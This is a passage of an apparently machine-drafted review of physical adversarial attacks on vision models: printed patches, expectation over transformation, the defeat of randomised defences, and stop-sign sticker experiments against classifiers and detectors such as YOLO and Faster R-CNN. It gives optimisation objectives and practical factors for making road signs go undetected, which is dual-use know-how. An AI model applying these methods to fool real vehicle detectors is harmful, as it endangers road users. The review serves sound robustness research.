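It is harder to say why Schack and colleagues' printed patches hid a bottle completely while these left it at 0.99. The two groups used different attacks, and this comparison kept the default settings of a standard software library. According to Schack and colleagues, the researchers who introduced DPatch, one of the two attacks in this comparison, initially tested it only digitally. Patch size could also matter, since 3 centimetres made a large difference on Schack and colleagues' bottle. The result is good evidence that a digital patch may fail when printed without adaptation, but it does not establish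 how effective printed patches can be.

### Distance and viewing angle

Distance weakens most printed patches. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, printed 30 kinds of patch designed to hide people and photographed them with an iPhone at several distances, angles and light levels. They were mainly testing defences, which try to find and remove a patch before the detector sees it. As the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres, the average precision for people rose from 60 to 85 percent, which means that the attack became weaker. (Their set-up lists distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, so the lower end of that range is unclear.)

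The attack also weakened as the light increased through five levels. This matches the result for Schack and colleagues' global patch but contradicts the results for most of their local ones. Defences performed worst within about 30 degrees of a frontal view, where average precision was 30 to 50 percent lower than at other angles. The experiment produced 540 frames, or 18 for each patch, which is too few to cover every combination of distance, angle and light.

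Several smaller tests agree that a moderate tilt does not necessarily stop a patch:

- *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) used printed patches 24 centimetres wide and ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The attack did best from the front and at 1 to 1.5 metres, and it still had what the paper considers acceptable success at 30 degrees to either side.
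- *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested printed patterns along the edges of traffic signs. With full knowledge of the classifier, the attack succeeded close to 80 percent of the time. Success was similar across viewing angles but fell with distance.
- *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a pilot with only four conditions. A patch on a bottle made YOLOv5 report a chair from the front and a television monitor at a 10-degree angle. On two other bottles, the detector still reported a bottle but drew the box in the wrong place.

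In one experiment, distance appears to have strengthened the attack instead of weakening it. The researchers who compared digital and printed patches also projected patches onto a model car 33 centimetres long, testing 81 combinations of projector, room light, distance and angle. The median fall in the detector's confidence was less than 1 percent at half a metre, 16 percent at 1 metre and 77 percent at 1.5 metres.

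Two features of the design probably explain this. The researchers computed a new patch for each combination, so no patch had to work at a distance it was not made for. The detector was also close to its limit, because beyond 1.5 metres it missed the car with or without a patch. An attack can look powerful when the object is already hard to detect, so a distance test needs to include the same object without a patch at every distance.

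*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* criticises much physical testing as unsystematic. Many studies present isolated successes, or report video-frame success rates that do not allow a fair comparison between patches. Its own tests use life-sized cardboard figures in a room with controlled light and show the patch on a screen. The researchers also show a black screen and random noise, to separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from the effect of covering part of the figure. Using a screen makes comparisons between patches more consistent, but it leaves out the printing losses, which were large in the experiment with the cup and the plant.

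### One patch from many viewpoints

Photographing one patch from hundreds of positions is laborious, and can be dangerous from a road. *AdvScene* uses computer-rendered views instead. The researchers photograph a real scene from many sides and reconstruct it with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of small, partly transparent coloured blobs. A computer can then render the scene from new positions. The researchers compute a patch for one chosen view, fix it to the object's surface in the reconstruction, and leave it unchanged while the virtual camera moves.

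The researchers checked the method against printed patches on seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They photographed each object from about 305 positions, then rendered the reconstruction from the same positions. An attack succeeded if a classifier whose weights they knew gave the label they had chosen. For comparison, they tried the more common shortcut of warping a flat image of the patch to match the viewpoint and pasting it onto the scene. The table gives the success rates in percent.

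| Distance | Angle from the front | Printed patch | Reconstruction | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 31.7 | 57.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
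| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |
| All | All | 45.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 |

The printed patches worked in a little under half of all photographs, even though the researchers had prepared them for changes in angle, size and light. The effect of angle also depended on distance, which testing at a single distance would not have revealed. Within 1 metre, moving from a frontal view to one between 15 and 45 degrees halved the success rate, but beyond 3 metres the same change lowered it by only about 4 percentage points.

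The 67 percent success rate at steep angles between 1 and 3 metres is odd because it is higher than the rate from the front. Perhaps the photographs in that group came mostly from objects that were easier to attack. With only seven objects, a few easy ones could greatly affect the rate in any row.

*AdvScene* reports 99.3 percent agreement between the reconstruction and the photographs, but this overstates how closely they match. The figure is 100 minus the difference between the two overall success rates, 45.3 and 46.0 percent, and does not measure agreement on individual pictures. Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction overestimated success by about 15 to 17 percentage points, and errors under different conditions partly cancelled in the overall rates. The pasted patch scored 93.5 percent by the same measure, even though it predicted 60 percent success at close range and steep angles, where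 the printed patch worked in about one of every 500 photographs.

That failure still matters because many digital tests of physical attacks paste patches in this way. The pasted patch keeps much of its frontal appearance when a real one would look very narrow. This result and Schack and colleagues' results with a coloured lamp show that a simulation can seriously overestimate an attack. In the rows beyond 3 metres, the simulation underestimated the attack, as the pasted patch worked less often than the printed one.

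The researchers then used the method on 59 reconstructed scenes of everyday objects, rendering 2,457 views of each by changing nine camera settings one at a time. Attacks designed to produce a particular wrong label worked best near the view the researchers had used to compute the patch, and success rates fell sharply as the camera moved away from it. Larger patches did better but failed at similar distances and angles. Success also depended on the patch's surroundings, and when the researchers moved a patch to another object of the same kind in a different scene, such as from one book to another, its success rate fell almost to the rate without any patch.

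Rolling the camera, which turns the picture within its own plane, had less effect than most other movements. Schack and colleagues had found that their global patch failed when they turned it more than 20 degrees in that plane. The two results may be compatible, because rolling the camera turns the patch and the object together, while Schack and colleagues turned only the patch. Rolling the camera is the closer comparison for a sticker on a sign, because the sticker turns with the sign.

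Finally, the researchers reconstructed 28 street scenes from Waymo vehicles' camera recordings and attached patches to traffic signs in them. They tested whether two public detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, would miss the signs, and subtracted the misses that occurred without a patch. The extra misses were less consistent than in the scenes of everyday objects and fell faster as the view changed. The pattern was also lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on one side and sees it at an increasingly oblique angle.

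These street scenes are the laboratory tests closest to driving, but each rendered view is a separate still image. The reconstructions leave out motion blur, weather and changing light. The researchers also had full access to the detectors, whereas an attacker would not normally have that access to the software in a production car.

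## Attacks optimised to survive changes of view and light

Kurakin and colleagues computed each perturbation for one fixed image. An attacker who expects a sign to be seen from different angles, at different distances and in dimmer light can simulate those changes while computing the pattern, and so favour patterns that still work under them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues named this method expectation over transformation (EOT) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). It is the main reply to the evidence that adversarial examples are fragile.

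### Averaging over simulated views

An ordinary targeted attack searches for an image that makes the classifier as confident as possible in the attacker's label. EOT searches for one that does this on average over many simulated versions of the image:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}}\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\, d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is the original image, or the colouring of a solid object's surface, and x′ is the altered version. Each t is one simulated change, such as a turn of 10 degrees in dim light, and T is the range of changes the attacker has chosen, with the probability of each. The classifier receives t(x′), and P is the probability it gives to the attacker's label. 𝔼 is the average over changes drawn from T. The distance d measures how different the altered and original versions look after the same change, on a colour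 scale that roughly matches human perception. A larger λ penalises visible differences more heavily.

EOT averages the logarithm of the target label's probability across views, which favours patterns that work in every view. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in nine views and 0.01 in the tenth, while another gives it 0.70 in all ten. The first has the higher average probability, but the second has the higher average logarithm (−0.36 against −0.47), so EOT would select the second.

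In one step of the optimisation, the computer draws a few dozen changes at random from T, applies each to the current pattern and runs the classifier on the results. For each version, it follows the gradient back through the classifier and then the simulated turn or dimming, to calculate how a slight change at every point of the pattern would affect the probability of the target label. It averages these gradients and moves the pattern slightly in the resulting direction, which raises the probability across the set as a whole, even if it lowers it in one or two views. The next step uses newly drawn changes, so a pattern that depends on one exact alignment gains little.

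Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack on stop signs similarly averaged over real photographs. EOT uses a simulation instead of photographs of the object, and the simulation has to resemble the real conditions.

### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT in simulation against Inception v3, whose weights they knew. They chose a random target label for each of 1,000 photographs, altered the photograph to produce that label, and tested it under 1,000 random changes. These included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, sizes from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original, slight changes of brightness, and noise. On average, the classifier gave the altered photographs the target label 96.4 percent of the time and the correct label 0.9 percent of the time. Under the same kinds of change, it gave the unaltered photographs the target label 0.01 percent of the time and the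 correct label 70 percent of the time.

They then applied EOT to 3D models of ten objects, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi. The attacks succeeded 83.4 percent of the time on average across 200 pairs of object and target label, but the rate varied widely between pairs.

For the physical test, Athalye and colleagues used a commercial colour 3D printer to make a turtle that the classifier should label a rifle and a baseball that it should label an espresso. They simulated every possible rotation, brightness from half to double and, because the printer's colours varied between prints, errors of up to 30 percent in each colour channel. Then they walked around the objects and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 photographs, gave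 it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

Many of the other wrong labels were similar to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. An attacker who would accept any wrong label would have succeeded in 98 percent of the turtle photographs and 90 percent of the baseball ones.

Lu and colleagues had seen no reason to expect one pattern to work across two viewing angles and a range of distances. The turtle is a clear counterexample for angles. It is weaker evidence about distance, because the simulated camera distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0, a factor of 1.2, whereas a car's distance from a sign changes by a factor of 4 as it approaches from 40 metres to 10. The test also covered only two objects, and it used a classifier, which did not have to find them in a scene. Preparing a pattern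 for several conditions doesn't guarantee a similar result elsewhere, as the weaker results for the printed patches in *AdvScene* show.

### The cost of a wider range

EOT offers no guarantee outside the range of changes the attacker simulated, so an attacker has reason to make that range wide. But Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range generally requires a larger perturbation. A pattern that must withstand only rotations of up to 30 degrees needs a smaller perturbation than one that must also withstand shifts and changes of size. By their measure of colour difference per pixel, the perturbations on the solid objects were about 100 times as large as those on the flat photographs, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

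The linear classifier with 10,000 pixels helps explain why these attacks need larger changes to the image. Suppose the image can land in any of 25 positions, within a square five pixels wide. Each point of the pattern is then multiplied by a different weight in each position, and EOT sets the point according to the average of those 25 weights. If the weights vary independently from pixel to pixel, they mostly cancel, and their average is typically about a sixth of the size of a single weight. Changing each pixel by 0.02 then lowers the score by about 0.64 in all 25 positions, compared with 4 when the position is fixed. To lower it by 4 in every position, the attacker has to change each pixel by about 0.12. With 121 possible positions, the required change rises to about 0.28, more than a quarter of the range from black to white.

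If the weights are constant over 20-pixel blocks, most of the 25 weights agree, and a change of about 0.023 per pixel is enough on average. EOT can exploit such coarse weaknesses, but it needs a much stronger pattern if the model doesn't have them. Some changes to the image are so severe that no adversarial example could survive them. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme case of replacing every pixel with a random value.

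Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Natural AE*, measured this trade-off on printed stop signs. They compared their own signs with two earlier attacks on detectors. The first, by Lu, Sibai and Fabry later in 2017, did fool detectors, but its perturbations were so large that Xue and colleagues thought people could no longer recognise the original object. The second, ShapeShifter, used EOT. Xue and colleagues photographed every sign from 45 positions indoors and 45 outdoors, at distances of 1 to 5 metres, and counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the stop sign or called it something else. The table gives success rates in percent. Perturbation size is the length of the difference between the altered and original images.

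| Printed sign | Size of perturbation | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu, Sibai and Fabry, weaker | 65,801 | 17.8 | 26.7 |
| Lu, Sibai and Fabry, stronger | 95,381 | 75.6 | 66.7 |
| ShapeShifter, weaker | 53,989 | 42.2 | 55.6 |
| ShapeShifter, stronger | 65,736 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Xue and colleagues, first sign | 35,266 | 73.3 | 60.0 |
| Xue and colleagues, second sign | 29,362 | 57.8 | 80.0 |

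A plain printed stop sign never fooled the detectors. Increasing ShapeShifter's perturbation by about a fifth raised its success rate by 38 percentage points both indoors and outdoors. Xue and colleagues' signs did nearly as well with much less perturbation. The researchers limited the area and strength of the changes and favoured colours found in ordinary graffiti and wear, so that the signs looked weathered. Attackers can evidently design less noticeable changes that still fool detectors, at least within 5 metres.

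The two signs by Xue and colleagues also worked best in different light. The first, computed with only small changes of illumination, worked better indoors, where it was darker. The second worked better outdoors, and Xue and colleagues suggest that the camera could not register its fainter alterations in dim light. The exact figures are uncertain because each setting had only 45 photographs, so one photograph counts for 2.2 percentage points. Still, the differences of 13 and 22 points suggest that light affects even attacks optimised with EOT.

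### Random transformations as a defence

If a small shift can undo an attack, a defender could shift every image on purpose. Luo and colleagues proposed cropping for this reason, and others added randomness so that the attacker could not predict the change. Xie and colleagues, for example, enlarged each image to a random size and placed it at a random position within a slightly larger frame, which gives 12,528 combinations. In their tests, the strongest attack left the classifier correct on 32.8 percent of the images it had originally labelled correctly. They considered an attack over many more of the combinations computationally impossible.

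An attacker doesn't have to try every combination. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used EOT with the defender's own random changes as T. A gradient computed for one random change is a poor guide to the next, which is why ordinary attacks had failed. But the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x))=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x))$$

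The attacker can therefore estimate a useful direction from a sample. For another randomised defence, which switched off parts of the network at random, ten draws per step were enough. Against random resizing, the attack reduced accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the classifier was wrong all ten times. They called the general problem obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence hides the direction the attacker needs but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Of the nine defences they examined from a 2018 conference, seven relied on this effect in some form. They defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

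The randomness a defender can add is also limited. The classifier has to recognise an ordinary stop sign after every change the defender might make, so the changes must be mild, and an attacker can simulate them. Even an enormous number of possible random choices may not help, because an example that fools the model on a moderate number of them often fools it on the rest (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019).

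Later defences have mostly repeated the pattern. The table gives each defence's accuracy, in percent, under an earlier or standard attack and under a stronger one. The image sets and the permitted perturbations differ between rows.

| Defence | Earlier attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding, 2018 | 32.8 | 0 |
| Best of five input transformations, 2018 | over 60 | 0 |
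| Tuned random transformations, 2022 | 70.8 | 6.3 |
| Ensemble everything everywhere, 2024 | 61.8 | 10.9 |

The third row comes from *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022), which tuned a mixture of random blurs, turns, colour changes and other transformations to be as robust as possible. Here the earlier attack was itself a standard form of EOT, and it had made the defence look strong. The paper attributes the difference between the two attacks to how much the estimated gradient varied from one random draw to the next. The new attack handled that variation better and succeeded on nearly all the images. On a second set of smaller images, standard EOT was almost as effective, leaving 33.8 percent accuracy against 29.9 percent for the new attack. A failed EOT attack is therefore weak evidence that a randomised system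 is safe.

The most recent defence in the table combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions with a vote among the network's layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) broke it only partly by averaging over the randomness. Computing the attack on a version with a simpler vote lowered accuracy from 54.0 to 32.6 percent, and averaging lowered it to 27.5 percent. More computation and other known techniques reduced it further. An earlier version of their report overstated the attack's strength because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit.

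Zhang and colleagues name three defences that have held up: training on adversarial examples, mathematical certification, and randomised smoothing, which trains a model on noisy images and combines many noisy predictions to give a probabilistic guarantee. Randomness can therefore be useful as part of a method that supports a guarantee, but adding it without such a basis rarely helps, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

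*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that randomness in a defence can even be harmful if the attacker can try repeatedly. An attack with an independent 10 percent chance of success on each attempt has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Repeated attempts help less when the attacker needs a car to miss a sign throughout its approach.

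All these attacks were digital, and the attackers knew exactly which random changes the defender might apply. Someone who prints a sticker has to guess how the imaging chain will alter it, and simulated light can differ greatly from real light. Because the attacks defeated random transformations, a designer should not count on the camera's unpredictability for protection, but the results do not show how often a sticker would work from a moving car.

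### Patches for unknown detectors

EOT averages over many views but uses a known model, so the resulting pattern may not fool a different one. When Xue and colleagues ran their photographs through other detectors, success depended heavily on the detector. The signs computed for Faster R-CNN fooled YOLOv2 in at most 7 percent of cases, and a third sign, computed for YOLOv2, fooled two versions of Faster R-CNN in at most 9 percent. Transfer to SSD MobileNet, a small detector, was much higher, at 31 to 78 percent.

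Two recent designs try to improve on this kind of attack. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* aims to make patches that still work at a distance. During optimisation, an algorithm repeatedly groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into clusters and gives each cluster a single colour. The optimisation adjusts the clusters' shapes as well as their colours, so that the finished patch consists of larger areas that blur less when the image shrinks. Grouping pixels only after the patch was finished gave no benefit. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 clusters were ineffective, which fits the trade-off between coarseness and strength in the linear example.

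*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, an attack designed for cases where the target model is unknown. It averages over two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, adjusting how much each counts, and over simulated changes of angle, colour and size. It also blanks out random parts of the patch during the computation, so that the effect doesn't depend on one small area. The hope is that a pattern that fools both detectors exploits a weakness that others share.

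Both papers include a baseline named AdvPatch and a patch of random noise, so their results can be roughly compared. The table gives detection accuracy in percent on a detector that was not used to compute the new patch, with the patches added digitally. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| | Cluster-based patches | AdvAD |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen detector | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
| Accuracy with random noise | 94.5 | 56.2 |
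| Accuracy with AdvPatch | 72.6 | 37.5 |
| Accuracy with the new patch | 68.9 and 71.1 | 32.1 |
| Physical test on unseen detectors | Results too poor to report | Pictures but no success rates |

The two columns use different measures. The cluster study scored only detections of people and treated the detector's output on clean images as ground truth, while AdvAD's figure is mAP over all object classes. Both attacks improve modestly on AdvPatch, by 1 to 4 points for the clusters and 5 for AdvAD. AdvAD's advantage on SSD shrank to 2.5 points on a second set of images.

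The two cluster-based patches reduced the accuracy of YOLOv2, the detector used to compute them, to 22 and 16 percent, compared with 25 percent for AdvPatch. They also beat AdvPatch at most distances between 2 and 9 metres in tests with cardboard figures. But the results jumped suddenly from one distance to the next, and in trials with real people the patches usually failed when the person moved or turned. The researchers also tested the patches physically on other detectors and described the transfer as "not good enough to be reported".

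Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, claim consistently high success in the physical world. They support this with example photographs of printed patches indoors and outdoors, but give no success rates or numbers of trials, so the photographs show that the attack can work but not how often. Their digital tests also give limited support to their explanation. Removing the adaptive balance between detectors weakened the attack by less than half a point on every detector. Removing another component, which used the detectors' class labels, made the attack on SSD slightly stronger. Adding SSD to YOLOv5 when computing the patch had a much larger effect. A patch computed for both detectors reduced SSD's accuracy to 21 percent, compared with 32 percent when the patch was computed without SSD.

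## Road-sign tests with a moving camera

The close-range photographs by Kurakin and colleagues could not show whether a perturbation keeps working as a car approaches a sign. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues drove towards adversarial stop signs and found that a detector still recognised them in most frames (*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*). A second group responded with its own altered signs, and over the following year each group changed the experiment in response to the other.

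### Printed stop signs, July 2017

Lu and colleagues started with 180 photographs of stop signs taken from a car. They cropped the sign out of 100 of them and altered each crop with three attacks meant to make the detector YOLO miss it. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, and L-BFGS, which searches for a small perturbation that still produces the wrong output. They allowed unusually large changes, up to 51 of the 255 brightness levels with the fast method, because they wanted to show that even a strong attack would fail.

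The attack pushed all of YOLO's outputs towards zero, including the bounding-box coordinates, although only the confidence in a stop sign mattered. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that this wasted effort and might have made their adversarial signs less effective.

They printed the crops on A4 paper and photographed them with a webcam from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. A large American stop sign is about 3.6 times as wide as an A4 sheet, so these distances correspond to roughly 2 and 5 metres from a real one. The table gives the percentage of prints in which YOLO found a stop sign.

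| Printed image | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65 | 28 |
| Fast method | 57 | 29 |
| Iterative method | 29 | 27 |
| L-BFGS | 34 | 33 |

At half a metre, the iterative method more than halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, none of the attacks had a noticeable effect, but YOLO missed 72 percent of the unaltered prints, so the comparison depends on the few signs it could still detect. Many of the original photographs showed distant signs, which YOLO has trouble detecting even without an attack.

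In one test, however, the attack became stronger with distance. Lu and colleagues also altered 30 crops to fool a traffic-sign classifier and tested the prints on YOLO. With the fast method, detection fell from 47 percent at half a metre to 7 percent at 1.5 metres, while for unaltered prints it fell only from 67 to 30 percent. They suggest that the classifier's perturbations were coarser and so easier to see from farther away, as one would expect from the linear example. The sample was small, though, and the 7 percent represents only two signs.

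For the road test, Lu and colleagues stuck larger prints on a real stop sign and mounted the webcam on the windscreen of a Lincoln. YOLO ran in the car, processing two frames per second. Over several approaches, it rarely misread an altered sign. It labelled one a sports ball in two frames but recognised it in the rest, and Lu and colleagues blamed both errors on low resolution and ordinary detector error. YOLO detected a real sign from farther away than any of the printed signs, altered or not, because the prints were smaller, blurrier and less reflective.

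The paper gives no frame counts for the drive. At two frames per second, a car going 40 km/h moves more than 5 metres between frames, so each approach produced few useful pictures. The drive is good evidence that these signs did not consistently fool YOLO, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

There was even less evidence on the effect of viewing angle. In the laboratory, YOLO recognised one altered poster at distances from 20 centimetres to 2 metres, except from one angle at about 20 centimetres, where it detected a toilet instead. It always recognised the unaltered poster.

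Lu and colleagues argued from these results that a car could protect itself with a rolling majority vote over recent frames, because a perturbation that worked at one distance might fail at others. They left open whether someone could make a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact".

OpenAI replied within days with *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), which presented images that fooled classifiers at many scales and angles, an early use of EOT. OpenAI also conceded that ordinary adversarial images fail under such changes, in one example after a zoom of 0.2 percent. According to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Nicolas Papernot, who had worked on several early papers about adversarial examples, also expected a more sophisticated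 attacker to use a pattern made for different angles. The two results did not contradict each other, because OpenAI had fooled a classifier and Lu and colleagues had tested a detector.

### Robust Physical Perturbations

That summer, Eykholt and colleagues introduced a method for road signs called Robust Physical Perturbations. It searches for the perturbation δ that minimises the sum of three terms:

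$$\underset{\delta}{\arg\min}\;\lambda\,\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

The mask Mₓ is a grid of ones and zeros the size of the image. Multiplying δ by Mₓ removes every change outside the areas where the attacker plans to put stickers. The first term measures the size of the remaining changes, and λ sets that term's weight.

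The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer can't produce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together its distances from all the printable colours, then adds up these products. A colour that exactly matches a printable one contributes zero.

The last term makes the attack work from different viewpoints. Each xᵢ is an image of the sign, drawn from a collection Xⱽ of real photographs and artificially altered versions of them. The function Tᵢ turns and resizes the stickers to match the sign in that image. The classifier f then labels the result, and J, which is averaged over the whole collection, is large when the label differs from the attacker's target y*. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs because they thought simulated changes alone could miss subtle physical effects.

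The position of the stickers also mattered. To choose it, the researchers first allowed changes anywhere on the sign, with a penalty that favoured altering only a few places. The changes were concentrated where the classifier was most vulnerable. The researchers then drew a mask over those places, shaped it to resemble graffiti, and recomputed the pattern.

The researchers attacked two classifiers. LISA-CNN recognises 17 kinds of American sign and was correct on 91 percent of its test images. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs but with American stop signs in place of German stop signs, was correct on 95.7 percent. For the laboratory test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, at distances of about 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by test, they fixed a phone to a car, started filming about 75 metres away, and drove straight towards the sign at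 up to 32 km/h. They cropped the sign from every tenth frame. The table gives the percentage of images labelled as the attacker intended.

| Altered sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, full-size poster | LISA-CNN | 100 | 100 |
| Stop sign, black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100 | 84.8 |
| Stop sign, graffiti-like lettering | LISA-CNN | 66.7 | – |
| Right-turn sign, altered arrow | LISA-CNN | 73.3 | – |
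| Stop sign, black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80 | 87.5 |

The attacks on stop signs aimed to make LISA-CNN classify them as speed limit 45 signs and GTSRB-CNN classify them as speed limit 80 signs. LISA-CNN labelled an ordinary stop sign correctly in every position and every sampled frame, so the stickers caused the errors. But some of the margins were narrow. From 1.5 metres at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN assigned a probability of 0.37 to the speed limit and 0.31 to the stop sign.

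Distance did little to weaken these attacks. The graffiti-like lettering failed in five photographs, all taken from 3 metres away or less. This is probably because the researchers cropped each sign and resized it to a fixed size before classifying it, so near and far signs filled about the same number of pixels.

### Classifier or detector?

In October 2017, Lu and colleagues replied to Eykholt's group with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the group's pictures and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published pictures. In the videos, including full-resolution versions that Eykholt's group supplied on request, the detectors found altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Both had more trouble with small signs, and YOLO began to miss them sooner than Faster R-CNN. Lu and colleagues gave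 no counts because they considered the effect too obvious to need a statistical test.

They argued that a classifier was the wrong target because no car receives ready-cropped pictures of road signs. Close cropping and resizing remove most of the effects of distance and angle, so fooling a classifier on the crops did not show that the pattern could withstand those effects. An attacker also had fewer pixels to change with the classifiers, which took 32 by 32 pixel images, than with YOLO, which based each prediction on at least 64 by 64. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings, which cropping removes.

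Eykholt and colleagues later confirmed that they had cropped every image by hand to match the pictures used to compute the attack. They then repeated the test of the black and white stickers with partly random crops that kept at least most of the sign. LISA-CNN gave the attacker's label in 70 percent of cases and some wrong label in 90 percent. GTSRB-CNN gave the attacker's label in 60 percent and a wrong label every time. Careful cropping had helped the attack but wasn't necessary for it to work. The new test answered only part of the objection, because the looser crops still removed most of the effect of distance.

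The October test used stickers computed for LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN against YOLO, which made it a black-box transfer attack. It is therefore unclear whether the stickers failed because detectors are harder to fool or because YOLO was a different model. Separating these explanations required computing a pattern for a detector. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a pattern that fools a detector, not that making one was impossible.

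### Signs computed for detectors

Two months later, they did it themselves. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They marked the eight corners of the sign in every frame by hand, so that software could paste the same pattern T onto each one with the right size and perspective. They then minimised

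$$\Phi(T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{b}\,\phi_s(b)$$

Here N is the number of training frames, b is a box that Faster R-CNN reports as a stop sign in frame i, and φₛ(b) is the detector's score for that box. The formula uses the highest score in each frame because the detector still finds the sign if even one box remains. The optimisation changed colours by one brightness level at a time, over hundreds or thousands of steps.

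It produced three signs. For the first two, the researchers stopped once the pattern fooled Faster R-CNN in 90 percent of a separate set of frames. For the third, they ran the optimisation much longer, and the pattern became extreme. When they pasted the patterns into video frames, Faster R-CNN detected the first sign in 1 of 110 frames, the second in 10 of 110 and the third in 1 of 40.

The printed versions were far less effective at fooling the detector. The researchers stuck them on a real stop sign and filmed them while driving past, with an ordinary sign nearby for comparison. Faster R-CNN found the first altered sign in 65 percent of frames and the ordinary one in 58 percent. For the second, the rates were 43 and 48 percent. Only the third had a large effect, with the altered sign found in 37 percent of frames and the ordinary one in 74 percent. Its success depended on the distance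 and the background. The table shows detection rates for the third sign in percent, combining the counts for a darker and a brighter print.

| Background and distance | Altered sign, Faster R-CNN | Ordinary sign, Faster R-CNN | Altered sign, YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, far | 0 | 82 | 0 |
| Trees, medium | 20 | 100 | 52 |
| Trees, near | 44 | 100 | 44 |
| Sky, far | 25 | 39 | 49 |
| Sky, medium | 12 | 58 | 81 |
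| Sky, near | 94 | 88 | 71 |

Faster R-CNN often missed the altered sign in front of trees, but found it slightly more often than the ordinary sign when the signs were close to the car and in front of the sky. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues later objected in *ShapeShifter* (2018) that low contrast with the background made the altered sign hard even for people to see, a possibility Lu and colleagues had already raised. Faster R-CNN found the ordinary sign in front of the same trees, so the trees alone don't explain the result, but the altered pattern may have blended into them. The ordinary sign was also smaller, 20 inches across instead of 30, which made it harder to detect and may have made the attack look weaker than it was.

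The third sign also resisted simple image clean-up. Halving the resolution of an image and then enlarging it again restored detection in all ten images with small perturbations computed for a single view. The same treatment barely changed detection of the printed sign, which the detector found in 72 of 209 frames instead of 78. Lu and colleagues suggest that small perturbations work by adding up many tiny numerical effects, while large ones create patterns that the network recognises.

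They had less success with stickers. When they confined the changes to a small region, the attack sometimes hid distant signs digitally but failed at medium and close range. Yet in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, published the same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) presented two rectangular stickers that hid a real stop sign from YOLO in most of a short video. The stickers also fooled Faster R-CNN in many frames, although the researchers had computed them for YOLO. In a blog post, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) added that both detectors found the sign only when the camera was about a metre away, too late for a car to brake.

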